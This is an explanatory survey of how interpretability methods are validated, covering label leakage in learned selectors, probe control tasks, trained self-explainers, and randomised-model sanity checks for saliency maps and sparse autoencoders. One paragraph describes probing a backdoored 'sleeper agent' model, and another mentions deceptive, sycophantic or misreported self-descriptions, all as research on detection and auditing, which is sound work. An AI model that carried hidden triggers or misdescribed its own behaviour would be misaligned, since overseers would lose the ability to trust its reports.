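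3. Look for sinks by adding up the attention that each position receives across many inputs and prompts. Rebuild the groups without the suspected sinks and see how much they change.
4. Score each head and layer separately on pairs matched for distance and direction. Test similar attention patterns as well as direct attention.
5. Choose the heads on one set of images and confirm the choice on another. Compare the final groups with groups built from position alone and from the similarity of activations.
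6. Keep the labelled images used to choose the heads out of any later scoring, because they have now shaped the prior.

If attention does no better than position at the fifth step, the researcher can use position instead, which is simpler and borrows nothing from the model.

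## Checking probes and trained explainers for leaked answers

Attention is at best an indirect sign of how a model reached its answer. Some explainers train on the answer itself, or on labels and descriptions closely tied to it, so they can score well by passing the answer on without describing how the model reached it. This problem is easiest to see in attribution methods that learn to select parts of the input.

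### How a selector can pass on the label

Many attribution methods test each input separately by deleting words or pixels over and over, which is slow. L2X and INVASE instead train one network, the *selector*, to mark the important features of any input in a single step. A second network, the *predictor*, sees only the marked features and tries to predict the label. The label can be the true category or, when researchers want to explain a model, that model's output. INVASE trains the two networks together to maximize, on average,

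log p(y | kept features) − λ × (number of features kept)

where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the label y, and λ is the cost of keeping a feature. L2X fixes the number of features in advance instead.

The aim is to find the fewest features that still predict the label. But Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training allows an easier solution, in which the selector can work out the label from the whole input and signal it to the predictor through its choice of features.

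Suppose a set of images contains two equally common classes, A and B, and the two top corner pixels are the same grey in every image. The selector keeps only the top-left pixel for class A and only the top-right pixel for class B, and replaces every other pixel with a value that no real pixel takes. The predictor learns that a visible left corner means A and a visible right corner means B. It is always right, even though the original values of those pixels carry no information about the class.

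With λ at 0.01, this code scores log(1) − 0.01 = −0.01. A selector that doesn't encode the label might keep 40 informative pixels, from which the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.97. That selector scores log(0.97) − 0.40 ≈ −0.43, so training favours the code. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature. On the MNIST handwritten digits, L2X identified the digit with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel.

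Testing on new images doesn't reveal the code, because the selector uses it on them too. Training a new predictor on the selector's choices doesn't reveal it either. A test called ROAR retrains a model on the masked inputs, so in the corner example the new model would learn the same code and also score 100 per cent. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises this objection to retrained evaluators in general, and adds that they take a lot of computation because each type of explanation needs its own evaluator.

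### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, is an evaluator that trains on random subsets of features, with a coin flip deciding whether to keep each feature of each training input. The coin flips are independent of the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the features that remain. With enough training, it approximates the probability of the label given the values in any subset. In the corner example, EVAL-X would have seen each corner pixel equally often in both classes, so the selector's accuracy would drop from 100 to 50 per cent.

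REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor learns from random subsets of the features, and its selector learns to choose a few features that let the predictor get the label right. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, it can't learn to read the label from which features were chosen. To check that this separate training makes the difference, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and optimization method but trains both networks together. The table gives the results on MNIST, where guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

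| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X drops from best to worst. However, the comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as the evaluator, so REAL-X's 86.7 per cent partly shows that its training worked.

EVAL-X is also less reliable for very small selections. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and keeping each one by coin flip almost always leaves between 350 and 434 visible, so the evaluator gets hardly any training on images with one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed about as well as separate models trained on each subset, but that check is only practical for a limited number of subsets. L2X's collapse is still convincing because one pixel can't reveal which of ten digits someone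 wrote.

### Features that decide which others matter

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep only the heart imaging for a patient with abnormal troponin and only the X-ray for a patient with normal troponin. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test was kept, so the explanation omits troponin even though it mattered for both patients.

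They tested this on artificial data with 11 random features, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others affect the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time on all three data sets. INVASE selected it in 38 to 47 per cent of cases, BASE-X in 25 to 35 per cent and L2X in 24 to 62 per cent. This is better evidence for REAL-X than the MNIST scores because the researchers knew the right features and needed no evaluator. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7 per cent of its selections on the first data set, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

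On that data set, INVASE also had a higher AUC than REAL-X when each method was scored with its own predictor (0.803 versus 0.782). When both were scored with EVAL-X, REAL-X had the higher AUC (0.774 versus 0.740). Someone who chose between the methods by their own predictors' scores would have picked INVASE, even though it usually left out the switch.

Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0 per cent accurate with its own predictor but only 54.0 per cent with EVAL-X, and the other jointly trained methods did no better with EVAL-X. Two radiologists looked at the regions each method had selected on 50 of the X-rays, in random order, and ranked the methods by whether those regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

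The radiologists had not trained with any selector and couldn't know its code, so their rankings don't depend on it. But they judged whether the regions would be enough for a doctor. A network might classify the same X-rays by some other sign, such as a hospital's marker in the corner. By that standard, a radiologist should give a low rank to an explanation that showed the marker, even if it were correct.

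### Later work on encoded labels

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces the leak to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces hidden features. If the selector hides a switch feature whenever it is positive, the predictor can learn that a zero means "positive". The selector can then leave out the switch half the time without losing accuracy. In the paper's experiments, INVASE identified the switch in about 51 per cent of cases, close to the predicted half, and L2X in about 58 per cent. INVASE found 83 to 90 per cent of the relevant features on these data sets, and correcting only its mistakes about the switch would have raised this to more than 99 per cent.

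Their method, also called Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from other examples. It trains the selector and predictor together, and the selector gives each feature j a mask mⱼ between 0 and 1. The predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

where xⱼ is the real value and x̂ⱼ is the random one. With a mask of 0.9, a real value of 2 and a random value of −1, the predictor receives 1.7. It can no longer easily tell which features the selector has hidden. In the median run, Hide&Seek identified the switch 100 per cent of the time, as REAL-X did, and it took about 5 seconds to train and run where REAL-X took 76.

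Random values could still be recognizable if they formed unlikely combinations, such as a small bill next to a huge payment. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by correlating all the features with each other, at up to 0.9, and the method still found the switch more than 99 per cent of the time. They say leakage is impossible in an idealized version of the method, in which masks are exactly 0 or 1 and the random values fit the remaining features.

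Random replacement doesn't rule out leakage, because a selector can also leak information by choosing *when* to keep a feature. Take a pixel of pure noise that is bright or dark equally often. For class A, the selector keeps the pixel if it is bright and otherwise replaces it with a random value, which is bright half the time. The predictor therefore receives a bright pixel in 75 per cent of class A images. If the selector does the opposite for class B, the predictor receives a bright pixel in only 25 per cent of those images, so it can predict the class from this pixel with 75 per cent accuracy. Encoding the class reliably would take many such pixels, which the penalty on kept features discourages.

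Stopping leaks doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. On real credit-card data with artificial labels that depended on a switch, 28 to 39 per cent of the features that Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

An explainer can also inflate its EVAL-X accuracy by choosing when to show a feature. Suppose 60 per cent of film reviews that contain "beautifully shot" are positive, 60 per cent of those that contain "far too long" are negative, and an explainer is working on reviews that contain both. It first predicts the verdict correctly, then shows only the phrase that supports it. EVAL-X gives the right verdict a probability of 0.6 each time, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, although each phrase is only weak evidence for the verdict. The average probability of 0.6 would reflect this better than the accuracy does. REAL-X's selector has the same weakness, since its training favours whichever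 features raise the probability of the right label.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers these cases. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which features the explainer chose helps to predict the label even when the values of those features are already known. They proved that ROAR, EVAL-X and a third score, FRESH, do not always rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and developed a score, STRIPE-X, that always does. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews. An explainer can therefore encode a label without any joint training, perhaps just by quoting the evidence on one side.

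### Probes that memorize

A probe trains on labels too, and it may learn to produce them without relying on the subject model to compute them. Suppose a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. If the activations only identify the word, a large enough probe can memorize that "river" is a noun and "sing" is a verb. Its accuracy will be high even if the subject model never computes parts of speech.

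Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain the method in their survey of the field. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels. For words, each distinct word gets one random label and keeps it, so "river" might always be in class 3 and "sing" in class 1. The subject model can't have computed these labels, so any success on them comes from the probe's ability to memorize. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two results:

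selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a simple linear probe is 93 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 65 per cent accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity is 28 points. A larger probe gets 95 and 90 per cent, so its selectivity is only 5 points. The larger probe is more accurate on parts of speech, but its result is much weaker evidence about the activations because it does nearly as well on the random labels.

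Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but a probe can also have high selectivity because it detects something correlated with the property. They mention that word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A probe that reads only frequency would do fairly well on parts of speech and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. To rule this out, a researcher could test the probe on nouns and verbs that are equally common.

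Researchers can also limit the probe's complexity. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, since a complex enough mapping can find a chosen structure even in a network with random weights. They also describe a method by Voita and Titov that counts a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a model that judges film reviews may carry the tense of each verb in its activations, left over from earlier processing, even though tense never affects its verdict.

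*Amnesic probing* tests whether the model uses the information by removing it. If w is the direction that the probe reads and h is an activation vector, the researcher replaces h with

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h̃ is (0, 4), which has no component along w for the probe to read. The researcher then checks whether the model's output changes. If it does, the removed information probably contributed to the output, although removing it may also have damaged other information along the same direction. If the output stays the same, the model may also store the information elsewhere.

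Researchers can also move the information instead of deleting it. They take the component along w from the activation for a past-tense review, insert it into the activation for a present-tense review, and check whether the output shifts accordingly. Both tests use the direction found by the probe but measure the effect on the subject model's output. That output is normally not used to train the probe, so the probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee success.

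### Labels from the subject model

That independence is lost if the probe's labels come from the subject model. Labelling by hand is expensive, so a researcher might ask a language model whether each of 10,000 comments is toxic and use its yes-or-no answers as labels. She then trains a probe on the same model's activations, and on new comments the probe matches the model's answers 95 per cent of the time. She reports that the model has an internal representation of toxicity.

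At the last layer, this result was almost guaranteed. The model computes its answer by comparing the final activation with an output direction for "yes" and another for "no", so the difference between the two directions, u_yes − u_no, is already a nearly perfect linear probe. It would predict the answers just as well if the model did not represent toxicity at all and answered "yes" to every comment with an exclamation mark. Removing this direction, as amnesic probing does, would also change the model's answers, so that test would add little evidence at this layer.

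Probing an earlier layer is more informative because it shows how soon the answer becomes readable, but the result still needs a baseline. If the probe predicts the model's answers 95 per cent of the time and a classifier that sees only the words of each comment does so 88 per cent of the time, the activations account for at most the 7-point difference.

The 95 per cent also does not measure how well the probe detects toxic comments. Suppose the model's answers are right 80 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy on toxicity could then be anywhere from 75 per cent, if it disagrees with the model only where the model is right, to 85 per cent, if it disagrees only where the model is wrong. The researcher needs human labels to know where in this range it falls.

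A probe trained on the model's outputs can help predict an answer before the model gives it, or find the layer where the answer first appears. To support a claim about toxicity, a researcher could train a second probe on human labels and test it on comments the model misclassifies. If the probe's predictions often match the human labels on those comments, the activations contain information about toxicity that the model's answer does not reflect. This result would still need a control task, because the probe might have learned to classify toxicity itself.

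Barez and colleagues describe a probe built from labels unrelated to the behaviour it had to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues built it for a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then misbehaves. They took the model's average activation on exchanges in which it is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes, and subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers no. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99. The probe could not simply have learned the answers, because its training data included neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. But the two kinds of input were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them. The probe detects triggered inputs well, but its success is weak evidence that the model represents danger.

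### Models trained to explain themselves

Researchers have also trained language models to explain in words what happens inside a language model. In the method of Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the training answers come from existing interpretability procedures. The researchers run a procedure on the subject model, record the result, and train an explainer, often a copy of the same model, to predict it. They did this for three procedures:

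- **Descriptions of SAE latents.** The explainer receives a latent's direction as if it were a word in its input, and has to describe what the latent responds to, such as city names.
- **Activation patching.** The researchers take an activation from "Rome is the capital of" and insert it into the model as it processes "Paris is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what.
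- **Input ablation.** The researchers add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer has to predict how the model's answer would change without the hint.

Li and colleagues tested the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can explain them. The table gives the main results for latents of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first column, a language model judged how well each description matched the existing label. In the other two, a *simulator*, another language model, used the description to predict where the latent or activation would be strong. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values, multiplied by 100. Whole activation vectors were a harder test because the explainers had trained only on latents.

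| Source of the descriptions | Match with existing labels | Simulator score, latents | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pretrained mapping | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
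| Existing labels | 100 | 43.3 | not tested |

The subject model did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and it needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training latents, it reached 71 per cent of its final match with the labels, while Qwen reached 35 per cent.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained the subject model about as well as the subject model explained itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, as Li and colleagues also suggest. A direction from Llama-3.1-8B has roughly the same meaning in a closely related model, whereas Qwen and the 70B model first have to learn a mapping into their own activations. When Li and colleagues trained that mapping for the 70B model in advance, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, so much of the "privileged access" in this task may come from not needing to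 learn a mapping.

The hint task is better evidence because the explainer receives only text and so has nothing to translate. Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of hints on its own answers exactly in 83.4 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 58.1 per cent. Without training, Qwen did so in only 8.9 per cent and seldom said that a hint had changed its answer. On activation patching, Qwen scored 64.0 per cent and Llama 54.1 per cent. But a copy of Qwen starts out with nearly the same answers as the original, so it might predict a hint's effect by working out what it would answer with and without the hint. That requires no access to how either answer was produced.

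### Errors that the explainer inherits

Training makes the explainer's output match the interpretability procedure's as closely as possible. If the procedure is wrong, an explainer that matches it well will reproduce its errors, and a test on further results from the same procedure will count them as correct.

Random errors are less serious. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels for city latents are wrong, each in a different way. The explainer can't predict these errors from the latents' directions, so it may learn to write "city names for all of them" and be more accurate than its training data. This may be why the subject model's descriptions had a slightly higher simulator score than the existing labels (45.1 to 43.3). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in those labels.

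Systematic errors in the labels don't average out. If the labelling procedure always produces "city names" for latents that fire on the comma after a city, the explainer learns to do the same and scores perfectly on new latents of this kind. Matching existing labels is therefore a circular test of whether such descriptions are true. The simulator score is more independent because it compares predictions with real activations. But Li and colleagues also trained the simulator on labels from the same public collection, so descriptions written in that collection's style may score higher.

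Patching and hint removal have no such labelling errors, since the researchers record what the model does, but people can still misinterpret the results. If several parts of a model carry the same fact, patching one of them may change nothing. An explainer that predicts "no change" is then right about the experiment, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the part plays no role.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's self-explanations against other evidence. If the model claims that a feature led to its answer, researchers should remove that feature and see whether the answer changes. They should also ask the same question in different words, since models sometimes contradict themselves. But consistent answers are weaker evidence than the removal test, because a model can repeat the same false explanation every time.

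### Self-consistency as a training aim

Some of the same researchers want to train for agreement between what a model does and how it describes itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models have persistent faults because ordinary training judges each answer separately. If a model agrees with whatever opinion a user expresses, each answer may look reasonable, and the fault appears only when one compares its answers to the same question from users with different opinions. Pres and colleagues propose training on a consistency function φ, which could, for example, be 0 if a model's answers to related inputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One of those answers can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

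They argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one and often requires no outside source of truth. They also expect consistent models to be easier to audit, because a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent across a wide range of questions.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model answers "Sydney" to ten differently worded questions about the capital of Australia, all 45 pairs of answers agree, but all ten answers are wrong. Pres and colleagues recognize that a model could also avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, empty answers, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. When they apply the idea to confidence, they need answers from outside the model to check whether a model that claims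 to be right 70 per cent of the time actually is.

For interpretability, it also matters whether training changes the explanation or the behaviour it describes. Suppose a model generates the claim that hints never affect its answers, but they do in 40 per cent of cases. Researchers could train it to describe this behaviour accurately, or they could train it to ignore hints until the claim becomes true. Pres and colleagues include both approaches in their framework, and both can lead to perfect consistency. The second might produce a better model, but the agreement would not be evidence that the claim was true when the model first generated it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the subject model fixed and training only the explainer.

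## Comparing with randomised models and randomised explainers

An explainer can score well without any leaked answers because the data or the network's design makes a high score easy. Two easily confused controls can reveal this. A *randomised-model test* runs the same explainer on a network with random weights to check whether a finding depends on what the subject model learned. A *randomised-explainer baseline* keeps the trained model but fixes key parts of the explainer at random values to check whether a high score depends on what the explainer learned.

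Suppose the latents of an SAE get an average interpretability score of 0.90. If an SAE trained on a random network gets 0.88, the 0.90 is poor evidence that the subject model learned any concepts. It is also poor evidence that SAE training found the right directions if an SAE with random directions gets 0.88 on the trained model. Both controls follow the same logic as control tasks for probes, which replace the real labels with random ones.

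### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied the randomised-model test to heatmaps that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't help anyone find errors in that learning.

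They randomised the weights in two ways. In *cascading* randomisation, they started at the output end of the image classifier Inception v3 and randomised its weights block by block, in 17 steps, until the whole network was random. In *independent* randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The two procedures gave similar results, as did tests on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

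| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after weight randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to the pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Changes |
| Gradient × input | The slope times the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | The average slope between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's difference from blank | Looks similar, but the signs change |
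| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes |

The results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients show that judging a map by eye can be misleading. The outline of a bird was still visible in both maps after several blocks were randomised, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

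Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input's outline appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Suppose a digit covers three pixels of value 1 on a background of zeros. The gradients on those pixels are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2 in the trained network, and −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 in the random one. Both maps are zero on the background and highlight the digit. They also rank the three pixels in the same order by absolute value, although the two networks' gradients have opposite signs on the first two.

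In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network performed no better than chance on new images. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave most of a digit positive relevance. If a map of a CT scan looks equally sensible when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

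Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's design. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. These units are all active or all inactive in a flat area of the image, but the pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues added that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture, which acts as a prior, and so could be useful for a task where knowing the architecture is enough.

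### When a bigger change is not better

Ranking methods by how much their maps change would also reward noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues compared the test with another way of judging saliency maps, in which they blurred the patches of an image that a map marked as important and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. On three image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better on this measure than gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network in shares. Both Guided Backpropagation and LRP had done worse than the other methods on the randomised-model test.

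One reason is how researchers measure change. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between images, depends on the covariance between the two maps being compared. If an explainer returns random pixels, its maps before and after randomisation have no covariance, so it gets an almost ideal score while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the randomisation test.

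Cascading randomisation also leaves the lower layers trained until the last steps. If those layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph of a fish, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strongly active regions also tend to keep outweighing weakly active ones. Binder and colleagues calculated that if the next layer's weights are random and the activations in one region are at least ten times those in another of equal size, the chance that the weaker region outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 per cent.

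In networks with *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may not change the output much. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. In such cases, a map that barely changes accurately reflects how little the network has changed.

These arguments are strongest for partly randomised networks. They don't fully explain why Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The blurring test is also inconclusive, because blurring an object's edges probably makes most classifiers perform worse. An edge detector might therefore do well on that test without using the network at all, and would make a useful baseline. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They recommend using the comparison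 only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) revises the test and presents evidence that its results depend on the images and the task. It uses images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for a random network. With only one object in the image, a map of that object would look right for almost any network.

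How researchers draw the random weights also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) introduces two new versions of the test. Smooth MPRT averages each map over several slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is randomised, instead of comparing maps. An explainer that returns pure noise should no longer pass, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation.

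### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on each of these versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
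- a copy randomised in the same way, except for the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matching output matrix
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears, as a control that should fail

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the latent most. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on this task.

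For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures for the trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than either was to the control. Using ten times as much training data for some of the models gave similar results.

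A random network can produce readable latents because it still turns each token into a consistent vector. In one randomised model, a latent responded to "small", and in the untrained model another responded to "papers". It is easy to describe such latents and predict where they will be active. The failing control supports this explanation because it removes the consistent link between a token and its vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, with any given word appearing rarely, and that random layers preserve or even increase this sparsity. Random layers seemed to do both in their experiments with artificial data, but the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

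Heap and colleagues found that a different measure did separate the models. This was the *entropy* of each latent's activation over tokens, which shows how widely the activation spreads. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose in later layers, while in randomised models it was generally lower and the latents did not become more complex with depth. High entropy isn't enough by itself to distinguish a trained model, because the control had it too. But only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

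Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper with the claim that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers. In the revised version, they conclude more narrowly that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture anything extra from trained models. They also cite work where the comparison came out differently, including an earlier result in which interpretability scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers and a study of chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained models.

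Their results also show that the choice of random network matters. On several measures, the copies with matched means and variances resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who compared only with the untrained model might mistake a difference in scale for a difference in learned features.

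This test doesn't apply to some findings, such as a low loss-added score, because a random network predicts text so badly, with or without the SAE, that it has no performance to preserve.

### A significance test against random computation

The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

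Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT. They gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and found several directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove chance correlations but not necessarily the probe's success, because the activations of a random network still depend on the words in the review, and words such as "awful" carry information about sentiment.

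They therefore propose comparing a finding with what the same method finds in many random networks. Let T be the score of the finding, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher randomises the network B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none matches the real model. If two do, p is 3/21, or 0.14. Twenty networks are therefore just enough for one test at the usual 0.05 threshold. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

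Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 20 random networks for each:

| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer is better, by a large margin | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech (BERT) | More layers are better | Only the middle layers are better, by a much smaller margin |
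| Location of places (Pythia-160M) | Even the embeddings are better | The final layers are better |

For the third probe, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so this result concerns what the later layers add. It is the strongest of the three results because the final layers performed about 25 standard deviations better than the random networks.

The sentiment result shows that accuracy above 50 per cent is the wrong standard for claiming that BERT has learned something about sentiment. BERT may still have done so, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each one, and the later layers showed a trend towards better results than the random networks.

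Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They see a deeper problem, which is that many different explanations can fit the same network equally well. Statisticians call this a lack of *identifiability*. Suppose a model can complete a sentence using either of two sets of components, A or B, alone. A researcher who finds A and one who finds B could both get results far better than any random network would give, and each might claim to have found *the* mechanism.

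To avoid this, they recommend that researchers specify in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The task is identifiable only if a single explanation has the lowest error. They also want researchers to test findings against more meaningful alternatives than random computation, and to report uncertainty, which should be large when many explanations fit equally well.

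### Freezing parts of the explainer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the subject model intact and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an *encoder*, which determines when each latent is active, and a *decoder*, which holds each latent's direction. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns how to use them.
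- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's weights stay at random values, so training can change only the threshold for each latent's activation and its direction in the decoder.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start at random values and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

They added the third version because ordinary SAEs seemed to do most of their learning while their directions changed little. After 5 per cent of training, one SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

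The experiments covered two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The next table gives the main results for layer 12 of Gemma, from SAEs that use the BatchTopK design and have about 160 latents active per token.

| Metric | Fully trained SAE | Closest baseline | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.88 (Soft-Frozen Decoder) | About 30% of Frozen Encoder latents score above 0.7 |
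| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 (Frozen Decoder) | 0.66 (Soft-Frozen Decoder), 0.64 (Frozen Encoder) |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 (Soft-Frozen Decoder) | 0.64 (Frozen Encoder), 0.55 (Frozen Decoder) |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 (Soft-Frozen Decoder) | 0.57 (Frozen Decoder), 0.48 (Frozen Encoder) |

The interpretability score again measures how accurately a written description predicts when a latent is active, here for 200 latents with 100 texts each. Half of each latent's texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing uses the single latent that best separates positive from negative examples of a concept, such as reviews with good and bad ratings. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, which tries to change one fact about a city at a time.

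The sparse probing result is the clearest reason for caution about a metric. Even with entirely random directions, the SAE kept 87 per cent of the fully trained SAE's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by luck. This resembles picking the ten best of 1,000 random latents, but here testing on new data may not reveal that a match was lucky. The encoder responds to real activations, so a latent that happens to separate good reviews from bad ones will probably do so on new reviews too.

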